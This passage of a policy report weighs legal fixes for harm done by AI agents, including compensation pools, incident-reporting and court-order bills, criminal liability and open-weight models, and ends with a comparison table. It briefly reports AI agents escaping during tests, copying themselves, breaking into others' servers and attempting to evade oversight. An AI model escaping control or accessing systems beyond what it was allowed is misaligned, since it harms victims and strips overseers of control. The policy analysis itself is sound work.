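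A compensation pool could pay both victims whose developer cannot cover their losses and victims of ownerless spread. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports an October discussion of mandatory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which requires nuclear reactor operators to buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a large accident. In the earlier example of 5,000 injured patients, the developer's money and insurance left $1.3 billion unpaid. Thirteen other companies could cover that by contributing $100 million each. To help victims of ownerless spread, the pool would have to pay without waiting for a court to identify the culprit. Careful companies would object to paying for careless ones, so contributions should depend on each company's safety record.

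PYMNTS reports that another bill, from Senator Jerry Moran, would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous incidents, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight or get past safeguards. Unlike the state laws, it would apparently cover some escapes in which nobody was hurt.

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That risk could come from a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. An order might stop a closed model quickly, but it would not affect copies of an open one. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might also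 fall far below the threshold. The bill would override some state laws on incident reporting and require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department instead.

### Security tests and getaway cars

Developers warn that liability could discourage the tests that reveal what a model can do. The concern is reasonable because a company that cancels a risky test may release a model it understands less well. Congress could shield from liability a developer that has an outsider check the test network, stops the agent immediately after discovering an escape, and promptly tells the victim. A developer whose engineers watched the agent explore a stranger's server instead of stopping it would lose that protection.

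RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, compares the Hawley-Murphy bill to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. It argues that only the people who commit a crime should be held responsible for it, and that heavy liability would slow American companies in their race with China.

The comparison works well for a deliberate release, where the man demanding the ransom corresponds to the robber, but not for an escape during testing, where the developer corresponds to the driver. Even when the agent belongs to a customer, the comparison doesn't always excuse the developer, because manufacturers do pay for accidents when they sell cars with defective brakes. The bill would be easier to defend if it said that a user's deliberate crime normally relieves the developer of responsibility, unless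 the developer had left out a safeguard that was cheap, effective and widely used.

### Whether to wait for the courts

Leonard Bailey, who once led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider charges under the present CFAA for incidents like the Hugging Face attack. He also doubted that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon, reads the existing law differently. He thinks only the first company could plausibly say it didn't know its agents might do this.

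Kajunju's point is good evidence of recklessness, but it doesn't prove that a developer intended a particular agent to enter a particular server. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Congress could answer Bailey's doubt fairly simply by punishing anyone who recklessly lets an automated program break into other people's computers, without mentioning AI. The rule would then also cover an old-fashioned worm that leaked from a laboratory, another case the CFAA seems to miss.

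The case for waiting is stronger in civil law. Ohm praises the common law as flexible enough for new situations, though he also wants Congress to adopt strict liability for serious injuries. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) disputes the assumption that AI's unpredictability makes causation impossible to establish. Judges can develop negligence law case by case, but they can't properly remove the word "intentionally" from a criminal statute. A new criminal offence also can't apply to earlier conduct, so the longer legislators wait, the more incidents it will never cover.

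### Developers of open-weight models

A duty of reasonable safeguards is hard to apply to a model that anyone can change. Keith reports that panelists expected liability to be harder to establish when several parties had modified an open-source model. If reasonable safeguards must survive such changes, companies may be unable to publish capable models. If the safeguards only have to make the model refuse criminal requests at release, the duty is pointless because an afternoon of retraining can remove them.

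Under a workable rule, a developer's liability would depend on what it could have known and done at release, such as whether it tested the model's ability to spread and held back a version that could spread unaided. Anyone who later removed the safeguards would be liable for that change. Small developers could share the cost of standard tests.

Even that rule would have limited effect, because the models that copied themselves in the experiments by Air and colleagues came from Alibaba, a Chinese company. An American court might claim authority over Alibaba but would struggle to enforce an order against it. RedState's worry about China is therefore partly justified, since the rule could burden American publishers while attackers download a foreign model. That worry is a weak argument about test escapes, where the developer and its computers are usually within reach of an American court.

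### Prosecuting only people who build for crime

A narrower policy would prosecute only people who build or adapt models for crime, and leave everyone else to regulators and civil courts. One argument for it comes from Keith's panelists, who warned against assuming that a developer has criminal intent because its agent broke the law. Companies might also disclose more if an honest report couldn't lead to prison. Prosecutors could still charge the man who releases a ransom-seeking worm and anyone who strips out a model's safeguards to sell it to gangs.

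But existing law already covers most of those people, so the policy would not close the main gap in criminal law. It would treat a developer that makes an honest mistake the same as one that reads repeated warnings and resumes its tests without fixing anything. Civil law can't fully make up for this, because a business that loses only money may have no claim.

It would make more sense to limit criminal liability to operators who consciously ignore a serious risk or leave an agent running after they discover a break-in. Developers that are merely careless would pay damages, and those that took reasonable care would be protected from prosecution and negligence claims. OpenAI's conduct would be a difficult case under this rule. Before resuming tests in July, its staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about, so a jury would have to decide whether they knew the fixes weren't enough.

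The table leaves out gaps in coverage, because existing rules already forbid the break-ins in all four fact patterns. The main exception is the dispute over whether states have a duty to stop attacks from their territory, which no national statute can settle.

| Repair | Responsibility gap | Proof gap | Remedy gap | Enforcement gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Narrows it for reckless operators and careless developers | Little effect | Helps if Congress removes the CFAA's limits on civil claims | Allows court orders against known operators and developers |
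| Law-following agents | Helps only if a statute says who pays for an agent's breach | Little effect | None | Prevents some break-ins, but regulators can't reliably test for it |
| Logs and traceable agents | None | Narrows it for developers and registered agents, not for criminals | Indirect, by identifying someone to sue | Speeds up tracing |
| Compensation pool | None | Lets victims recover without proving who was responsible | Narrows it, including for ownerless spread | None |
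| Moran's incident notices | None | Preserves some early evidence | None | Warns authorities sooner |
| Anthropic's court orders | None | None | None | Can stop a closed model in extreme cases |
| Prosecuting only those who build for crime | Leaves it open | None | None | Concentrates police on deliberate offenders |
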